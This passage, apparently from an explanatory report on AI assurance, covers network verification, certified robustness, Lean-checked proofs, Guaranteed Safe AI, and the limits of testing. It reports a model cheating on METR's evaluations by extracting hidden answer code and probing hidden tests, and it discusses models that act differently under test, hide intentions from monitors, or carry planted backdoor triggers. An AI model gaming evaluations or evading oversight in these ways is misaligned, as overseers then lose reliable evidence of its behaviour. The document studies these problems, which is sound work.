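Interval bounds like these are quick to calculate but can be too pessimistic. Take the output max(0, a) − max(0, a − b), with the same ranges. It always equals b, so it is never below 0.1. But the first term can be as low as 0.4 and the second as high as 0.5, so interval bounds prove only that the output is at least −0.1. They combine the lowest a in the first term with the highest a in the second, even though a must have the same value in both. If the verifier splits the range of a into four equal pieces and bounds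 the output on each, the lower limit rises to 0.05, which proves that the output is always positive. The best verifiers use tighter bounds, but they also split the problem when those bounds are too loose.

A verifier of this kind requires access to the numbers the network learned in training, so someone who can only run the network can't use the verifier. But nobody has to understand what the numbers mean, and the same is true when an auditor runs software that uses them to search for failures.

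### Collision avoidance for drones

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network took as input the speed and course of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and produced advice for the drone to carry on or turn.

Each network had 300 ReLUs. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a brute-force proof might have to check 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. Earlier specialised tools had worked only on very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

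To prove that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course, their verifier, Reluplex, searches for an input that fits this description and produces that report. It writes the network as equations and inequalities and tries to adjust the values until they all hold, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to be wrong. It considers a ReLU's two cases separately only when adjustment isn't enough. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it establishes that there is none, it has proved the property. Katz and colleagues proved the collision-course property, and also that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

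The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In the 2026 round of an annual competition for verifiers, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. Each refutation gives the engineer a specific situation in which the network breaks the rule.

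Proving a property doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on the sensors, how quickly the drone responds and what the other aircraft does.

### What verifiers can handle now

The competition's main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the 24 groups of cases.

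| Network's task | Learned numbers | Property | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice obeys a safety rule | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Any breach of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its label | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
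| Classifying images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers because their designers had shrunk them to make them easier to verify. The winning verifier still left 77 of the 200 cases unsettled.

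The traffic-sign results show that a good test score can be a poor guide to robustness. Two of the three networks recognised more than 95% of German signs correctly, but the winning tool found small changes that altered the answer in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any case safe.

Most of the image properties concern one particular picture and slightly altered versions of it. A proof that a photograph of a stop sign keeps its label under small changes doesn't show that the network will recognise the next stop sign. A proof covering every picture of a stop sign would be far more useful, but nobody knows how to define that set mathematically.

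Sentences raise a similar problem. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verified network received only those numbers. The researchers generated rewordings, converted them too, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside it. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in real text.

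Proving something about a whole chatbot is much further off. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^100 possible inputs of 20 pieces, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. The paper concludes that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with enough structure for software to reason about them as a group. Even then, the proof would need a mathematical definition of the property, and there isn't one for "never gives dangerous advice".

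### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,135 answers from competing verifiers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool produced 955 of them, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, but even the winning tool produced one.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but the designers of the cases had removed most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose a faulty verifier.

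Another problem is that many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so the network can behave slightly differently from its mathematical description. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Certifying predictions with noise

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change up to a given size will alter a particular prediction. Developers can train a network to make this easier to prove, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Kaulen used some of the best current methods to train six networks that he contributed to the competition. One, designed to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier could also prove that no such change would alter the answer. For a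 similar network designed to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proposed a different approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It works on networks too large for a verifier, because it only requires running them:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel.
2. Run the network on each copy and take the most common label as the answer.
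3. From the count, calculate a share p that the label's true share almost certainly exceeds.
4. If p is above one half, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The method works because a small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies that the network classifies, so the winning label's share can fall only gradually. The formula gives the smallest change that could bring that share down to one half.

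Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the safe distance is 0.32. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A single value could change by almost a third of its range, which would be easy to see. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input picture, each can move by only 0.0008, about a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

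Larger guarantees are harder to get. If all of 1,000 noisy copies got the same label, p would be about 0.997 by the rule of three, and the safe distance would be 0.69. More noise would increase the distance but make the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter got 49% certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.5.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p comes from a sample. Still, someone can obtain a mathematical guarantee about infinitely many inputs by running a black box. This supports Shen's view that running a system can be enough.

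### Learning under a constraint

A developer can also build a guarantee into training. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes learning algorithms that let the user set a constraint and the highest acceptable probability of breaking it. Each algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising model and the rest to test whether that model meets the constraint. If the test isn't convincing enough, the algorithm returns no model. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on predicting students' grades without bias against either sex and on adjusting insulin doses for simulated patients.

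Suppose a lender requires that the approval rate in one town be no more than 5 percentage points below the rate in another, and accepts a 5% chance of getting a model that breaks this rule. The algorithm finds a model that approves about half of all applicants, with a gap of 2 points in the data held back for testing. If those data cover 500 people from each town, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7.2 points, so the algorithm returns nothing. With 5,000 people from each town, the upper limit falls to 3.6 points, so the algorithm returns the model.

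The 5% describes the algorithm, which would return a model that breaks the rule in at most about 5% of runs if the lender repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data. The figure would no longer hold if the lender kept adjusting a rejected model until one passed on the same held-back data. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants resemble those in the data, as other statistical guarantees do.

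This approach makes the developer responsible for testing the constraint before anyone uses the model. Returning "no model" is less misleading than returning a model that only seems fair. The lender still has to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates.

### Checking each output instead

Sometimes a system needs no guarantee because people can check its output. For example, anyone can trace a path through a maze to see whether it is blocked, whatever software drew it. Mathematical proofs can also be checked this way when they are written in a language such as Lean, in which a fairly small program can check every step.

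OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model had solved ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the company published a 249-page manuscript with Lean proofs of all ten results. None of the proofs contained "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. But a mathematician doesn't have to trust OpenAI or Astra about the steps, because she can run Lean's proof checker herself.

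Without a formal proof, a reader needs an expert to check a result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Many of the 722 manuscripts in the company's October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI said that the results without them could contain errors.

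After Lean has checked a proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians meant by the original problem. This is usually far easier than checking a long argument. It is still necessary, because a mistake in a definition can leave the theorem describing objects that don't exist, and Lean will accept it anyway. For example, any statement about all whole numbers that are both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers.

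The same applies to computer code. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects this problem to matter more as AI systems write more of the code and proofs. She writes that trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need better ways to inspect them.

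Experience with verified code suggests that a proof guarantees only the parts of a system it covers, and only if its assumptions are true. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate code into a form computers can run, and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler whose main stages had been proved correct, did far better than the rest, and the errors they found in it were in parts the proof didn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) later found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. These bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified software around the systems.

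Output checking can also make it safer to use code that an AI system wrote. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It had no recorded wrong answers. A user can check one of its counterexamples by running the network on it, but she can't check its proofs as easily.

This approach has the same limit as explanations that people can check, because no program can decide from a scan and a proposed diagnosis whether the diagnosis is right. Even with a checker to reject invalid proofs, the system may not find a valid one.

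### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues wanted to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. The 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. People looking for failures may miss some, and a system could behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. They noted that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

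"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that a safe system should come with a guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally this evidence is a proof, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

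A water tank makes a simple example. An AI system controls the drain, and the tank overflows at 100 litres.

- The world model states that between 0 and 2 litres flow in each minute and that the drain can remove up to 3.
- The specification is that the tank never overflows.
- A simple safety device opens the drain fully for the next minute whenever the level is 95 litres or more.

Suppose the level starts below 97 litres. If it is below 95, it can rise by at most 2 litres in the next minute, so it stays below 97. If it is 95 or more, the drain removes 3 litres while at most 2 flow in, so the level falls. Either way it is below 97 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. This proves that the tank never overflows, whatever the AI system does at lower levels, and the proof doesn't require understanding how the system decides.

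If a storm sends in 5 litres a minute, the tank will overflow. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model was wrong.

### Can anyone supply the world model and the specification?

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a world model or a specification for open-ended tasks. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that in the physical world we can at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. An assistant's advice affects people through what they do with it, so the assistant's world model would have to predict how people behave. This is hard to do under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

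The specification is difficult for a different reason. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system must never do anything that may plausibly cause harm to a person. This rule requires formal definitions of "harm" and "cause", which they concede are not easy to give in general.

Their paper offers some replies. A world model needn't be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The tank's designer could assume an inflow of up to 5 litres a minute and install a bigger drain. Where experts disagree, the verifier can use several world models or several specifications, perhaps weighted by how likely each is to be right. Designers can also sometimes define harm for one setting, as with an overflowing tank. Ammann adds that software can monitor a system in use and raise an alarm when observations no longer fit the model, which would give the tank's owner some warning of the storm.

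These are good answers for tanks and power grids, but much weaker ones for a general assistant. A world model broad enough to cover every way a person might react to advice would rule out nearly all advice. Using several definitions of harm doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues also object that any test relies on strong assumptions, such as that the cases in use will resemble those in the test. Moving from tests to proofs doesn't avoid this problem, because engineers still have to check the world model against observations, and it can fail in the same way when conditions change.

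The proposal does make those assumptions explicit. An engineer who reads "at most 2 litres a minute" can ask about storms, whereas the assumptions behind a test score may never occur to anyone. Its supporters also compare AI to bridges. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, so a guarantee can be useful even if the model behind it is imperfect. But London pointed out that structural engineers know almost all the causes involved.

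### Funded work in 2026

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, has since taken over. When it began in 2024, its aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's proposals.

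ARIA has changed both the methods and the aim of the programme. It had planned to pay a team to develop the machine-learning abilities the programme needed, but dropped the plan shortly before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the director said he now expected many of those abilities to arrive soon anyway and would probably not have chosen any team. According to Ammann, the £18 million went instead to open-source tools that let AI systems write formal models and proofs. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

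ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting applications, which it reviews quarterly, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

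The new focus is closer to checking outputs than to guaranteeing how a general-purpose AI system will behave. ARIA didn't attribute the change to the critics' objections, but the new focus avoids the worst of them. People wrote the rules of a programming language and can state them exactly, but nobody can state exactly how a patient will respond to advice.

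## What can guarantees about behaviour miss?

When nobody can write a specification precise enough for a proof, people have to rely on tests, which cover only the cases they include. If none of those cases triggers a fault, the test results will be the same as if the fault didn't exist. Someone may still find the fault by inspecting the model, or by running it on an unusual input if they think to try it.

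### Two models with identical test results

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a preprint from August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis prove that a sound model and a faulty one can agree on every measure that testers calculate from a sample of predictions, yet perform very differently in use. They call this result the separation theorem.

The proof constructs such a pair. In an invented example, a lender is choosing between two models that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The application form has a box that is ticked if the application was made through a phone app. The app hasn't launched yet, so the box is empty on every past application the lender uses for testing. Model A ignores the box. Model B makes the same calculation as A but reverses its answer whenever the box is ticked. After the launch, 20% of applications come through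 the app.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in testing (box always empty) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy in use, box empty (80% of cases) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy in use, box ticked (20% of cases) | 95% | 5% |
| Accuracy in use, all cases | 95% | 77% |

Model B's 77% is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%. The lender couldn't have seen this coming from the test results, because both models gave every test applicant the same answer with the same confidence. Conformal prediction would also have produced the same lists for both. Testing on a million past applications instead of a thousand wouldn't have helped, because the box was empty on those too. An alarm based on these results that wrongly flags 5% of sound models will also flag Model B only 5% of the time.

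Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on a simple model. They added an input that was zero in every test case and gave it a large weight in one of two otherwise identical copies. Both copies were right on 82.4% of test cases. When the input became active, the altered copy's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

Tests can miss the difference between the models even if the input is occasionally active. If one test application in 1,000 had a tick in the box, Model B would make about 51 mistakes per 1,000 instead of 50, which nobody would notice. A second theorem in the preprint shows more generally that the less often the input is active, the smaller the difference in test results, while the difference inside the models stays just as large.

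### Would a tester know what to try?

The separation theorem is narrower than the preprint's title suggests. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that such pairs can exist, not that models in use typically contain such faults. It also covers only what testers can learn before release from the kinds of cases they already have. After release, software that monitors incoming applications could detect ticks in a box that had always been empty, before any borrower defaulted.

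A tester could also tick the box herself. If she resubmitted 20 old applications with that one change, Model B would reverse all 20 answers. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because it counts only predictions on the sampled cases. The preprint concludes that, under the theorem's assumptions, nobody can certify a model against such faults before release without seeing inside it. But those assumptions rule out choosing inputs, and Shen's argument was about someone who can run the model on any input.

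The theorem therefore doesn't refute Shen, and the dispute depends on whether testers would know what to try. On a form with 50 yes/no boxes, testing each box takes 50 changes, and testing each pair takes 1,225. If the fault appears only with one combination of all 50 answers, the tester has to find that combination among about 10^15.

An attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to guess. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages readers of 11 war-reporting Telegram channels would forward most. To simulate an attack, they added a rare phrase to up to 80% of the popular messages in the training data, so the model learned to treat it as a sign of popularity. Adding the phrase to an unpopular message then fooled the model 88% of the time, up from 28% without the attack. Conformal coverage stayed at about 90%. Accuracy on data with the same planted phrase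 rose from 73% to 89%, because the phrase made popular messages easier to recognise.

The model's weights did change as the attack grew stronger. Their difference from a reference model's weights rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on the preprint's scale, where 0 means the same pattern of weights. This rise was a useful clue, but an auditor who applied the preprint's certification limit of 0.20 would still have passed the compromised model.

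The same attack on a small language model was even harder to detect. Once the phrase appeared in 20% of one class of training messages, adding it to a message from the other class worked 99% of the time, compared with 39% for the same model without the attack. Coverage on ordinary messages hardly changed. A check of which words influenced the model also missed the phrase, because it used only ordinary messages, where the phrase never appeared. In a simple model, an auditor can read the weight of every possible word, including words nobody has used yet. An explanation of how a language model handled particular messages covers only those messages, so it can miss the same things as a test on them.

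Access to a model's internals doesn't always help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a fault that nobody can feasibly find by running the model. Under the same assumptions, certain training methods let the developer plant a fault that nobody can feasibly find even with full access to the model's weights and training data.

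### A fault that researchers found by reading

The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because intensive care had lowered the death rate among past asthma patients. No attacker planted this fault, and it didn't depend on an input missing from the tests. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them will look accurate on past patients. But if a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, four times as many asthma patients will die.

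*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for deciding which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died at higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers never saw this rule inside the neural networks, but concluded from the readable model that the networks must have learned it too.

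They knew several ways to correct the networks' treatment of asthma, such as retraining them without that feature. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more intensive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They instead used logistic regression, which had picked up the same pattern for asthma but was easy to correct.

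Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Its graphs show how each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs revealed two more possible faults, lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. Using a readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy here. The model scored 0.857 on the ranking measure, against 0.843 for logistic regression, which the old neural networks had beaten by about 0.02 on these data.

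A tester who could run the neural network but not look inside it might also have found the asthma problem. She could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and seen the predicted risk fall. The records had 46 features, so she could have checked every one, and even all 1,035 pairs, in an afternoon. Like the researchers who read the rule, she would have needed enough medical knowledge to recognise the result as dangerous. The case is strong evidence against relying on a model's accuracy on past patients, but weaker evidence that someone has to see inside the model.

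Like London, Caruana (2022) holds that whether the model is right depends on how it is used. He said it was good for health insurers but needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatments. In Shen's terms, the model meets the insurer's contract, which concerns patients under existing care, but breaks the doctor's.

### Agents in changing surroundings

A loan model or a pneumonia model turns one form into one number. A general-purpose agent is a language model that carries out many kinds of task using tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. Its behaviour depends on the tools, its instructions, what has happened so far in the task and whatever it comes across.

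Tests of an AI agent don't show how it would use tools it didn't have during testing. If testers let an agent read files but not delete them, they can't learn when it would delete one. A customer who later gives it that permission is using a configuration that nobody has tested.

Testing every arrangement separately soon requires a very large number of trials. Five optional tools make 32 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so showing it for every combination would take about 96,000, unless testers have good reason to think that results from one combination apply to another. Varying the instructions as well would require even more.

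An agent's actions also change the situations it faces later. If it overwrites a file early in a task, every later step starts with the changed file. Two attempts at the same task can therefore lead to very different situations, and testers see only the paths the agent took in their tests. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when this happens, behaviour alone can't establish what the model is disposed to do outside the test.

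### A score that depends on the treatment of cheating

Even with a fixed set of tasks, testers may disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person takes on tasks at which the AI agent succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running.

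The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work.

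| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can make such a difference. Out of ten long tasks, an agent solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops those four tasks. The agent's time horizon could therefore be shorter than these tasks, longer than them or about the same length, depending only on how the tester scores cheating.

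Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure.

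Counting cheating as failure seems best for a customer who wants working software, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that copied the answer might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure partly depends on the test. To judge whether the model was dangerously capable, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

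METR also found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, it would probably catch more serious misconduct too. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't show which.

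### Combining behavioural and internal evidence

Shakhovska and colleagues propose that a system should have to pass checks on both its predictions and its explanations. They define its competence envelope as the range of conditions in which the predictions are reliable enough and the explanations remain faithful and stable. Outside that range, the system should decline to answer or pass the case to a person. The conditions include how much the data have changed since training, how much training data there was, whether anyone has tampered with the data, and whether the hardware is working properly.

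The table shows some of their results from the Telegram messages. The last column measures how far the model's weights differ from those of a reference model. To be inside the envelope, a model needs coverage of at least 88% and a difference of at most 0.20.

| Training messages | Month of test | Coverage | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 95% | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | May | 81% | 0.13 |
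| 300 | January | 91% | 0.33 |
| 300 | May | 84% | 0.33 |

Only the first row passes both checks. By May the news had changed and coverage was too low. A model trained on only 300 messages had unstable weights from the start. The researchers conclude that neither check can replace the other.

This conclusion follows partly from the choice of measures. The model wasn't trained further after learning from January's messages, so its weights couldn't change by May. Conformal prediction gives longer lists when a model is bad, so coverage can look fine even with very little training data. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the shortage of training data without anyone looking at the weights, because cutting the data from 4,000 messages to 300 reduced accuracy in January from 87% to 72%.

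A better test of internal evidence is whether it helps predict how often a model will be wrong. It can, but the gain depends on the data. On Reddit posts about the climate, the checks on predictions accounted for 57% of the variation in the model's true error across conditions, and adding the checks on explanations raised this to 67%. On the Telegram messages, adding them raised the figure only from 74.8% to 75.5%.

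The method also seems least ready for language models, where it is most needed. In the preprint's language-model experiment, the explanations varied so much between training runs that their average instability was at or above the limit, however much training data the researchers used. If no language model can qualify for a certificate, the certificate can't help anyone choose between language models.

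Other proposals use internal evidence to direct the testing. For example, a tester who knows that a classifier relies on spoons knows what to photograph. Shen adds that automated searches for revealing inputs can struggle more than people do to keep those inputs realistic. Caruana's project suggests that testers could also direct their tests when the model is a black box. They would train a readable model on the same data, look for patterns that an expert finds suspicious, and then run the black box on cases that would expose those patterns. This would catch patterns that both models learned from the data, but not a fault that exists only in the black box.

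When a company keeps a model private, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest giving outside evaluators access under agreed terms, or depositing the model's weights with a third party. The evaluation could also run on secure hardware, so that evaluators can analyse the model without taking a copy.

METR wants evidence from inside the developer as well as inside the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents during internal use. OpenAI also did not penalise the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning, which METR considers important because such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says that tests before release can't show whether future models have merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

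## Who needs an explanation for reasons other than trust?

An evaluator who looks inside a model is usually trying to predict what it will do. Other people want an explanation for purposes that no prediction can serve, however reliable. For example, a developer has to repair a fault, and someone who was refused a loan may want to challenge the decision.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that explanations should serve the interests and demands, or desiderata, of the people who operate, improve, deploy or regulate AI systems or live with their decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on AI in the construction industry, summarises the framework as giving each desideratum two sides. The substantial side is that the system has the property someone wants, and the epistemic side is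 that the person can tell whether it does. For example, a bank's customers want its lending model to be fair, and they want to be able to find out whether it is.

A behavioural guarantee can satisfy both sides when the guaranteed property concerns what the system does across many cases. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know why one decision went against her.

### Developers, deployers and professionals

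An organisation deciding whether to deploy a system may need no explanation. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) gives the example of a deployer that wants to know whether a system can inform its employees' decisions and reduce costs. A trial with those employees would show this better than any explanation of how the system works.

Developers need to know why a system fails as well as how often. Suppose a test shows that a lending model wrongly refuses 8% of self-employed applicants and 2% of everyone else. The developer now knows which applicants are most affected, but not why. Perhaps the model treats one bad month's income as typical of the whole year. An explanation of several wrongful refusals might point her to the income field, and she could then change that field and run the model again to test whether it was the cause.

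*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), a study based on interviews with organisations, found that developers were the main audience for explanations. Engineers and data scientists mostly used explanations to audit models before deployment, and few organisations showed them to end users. Unfaithful explanations also harm developers least, because developers can test what an explanation suggests. If an explanation wrongly identifies the income field as the source of a problem, a developer loses an afternoon checking it, but an applicant given the same explanation has no way to find out that it is false.

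Even developers can often manage without explanations. Researchers traced the pneumonia model's poor results in Indiana to differences between hospitals largely by changing the training data. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that some philosophers think explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that cleaning the data or detecting unfamiliar inputs is often a more efficient remedy.

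Professionals have to justify their decisions to other people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes engineers and managers who use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers and clients. A guarantee provides part of a justification, since a radiologist can cite a good trial as her reason for relying on the software. But a patient who asks why she needs an operation wants reasons about her own body. The radiologist can give those reasons from her own reading of the scan, whether or not they match what the software computed.

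A loan officer who knows nothing about an applicant except the model's score can only give reasons that come from the model. If the model's explanation is unfaithful, she will give the applicant false reasons in her own name.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their yearly income in thousands of pounds and subtracting twice their debts in thousands, then another 5 points if they are over 60. It lends to people with at least 15 points. One applicant is 62, earns £38,000 and owes £6,500, so she should get 38 − 13 − 5 = 20 points. But a clerk has entered her income as £28,000, so she gets 10 points and the lender refuses her.

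When she complains, the lender replies truthfully that its decisions are 95% accurate. A lender can be this accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the people it refuses. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 60 would default, and that the lender refuses 20 of the first group and 30 of the second. It is right about 950 people, or 95%, yet 20 of the 50 people it refused, or 40%, would have repaid. Even if the applicant knew this, she would not know whether she is one of the 20, let alone that someone mistyped her income.

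A counterfactual explanation might reveal the mistake. At least three such explanations are true of her application, because each describes a change that would add exactly the 5 points she lacks.

| If this had been different, she would have got the loan | Does it help her get a loan next time? | Does it help her challenge this refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £33,000 | No, she already earns more | Yes, it exposes the error |
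| Debts of £4,000 | Yes, but at a needless cost | No |
| Age of 60 or under | No | Yes, if the law forbids counting age this way |

If the lender sends her only the counterfactual about debts, she may spend £2,500 paying off debts and reapply, when all she needed was a correction. An honest explanation can therefore leave her worse informed about her real problem than a copy of her record would. Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion about a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the applicant's debt-to-income ratio wrongly. They recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm their records, and rerun the application if anything was wrong. This would catch the error whichever counterfactual the bank would have sent, without anyone having to look inside the model.

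### What counterfactuals can support

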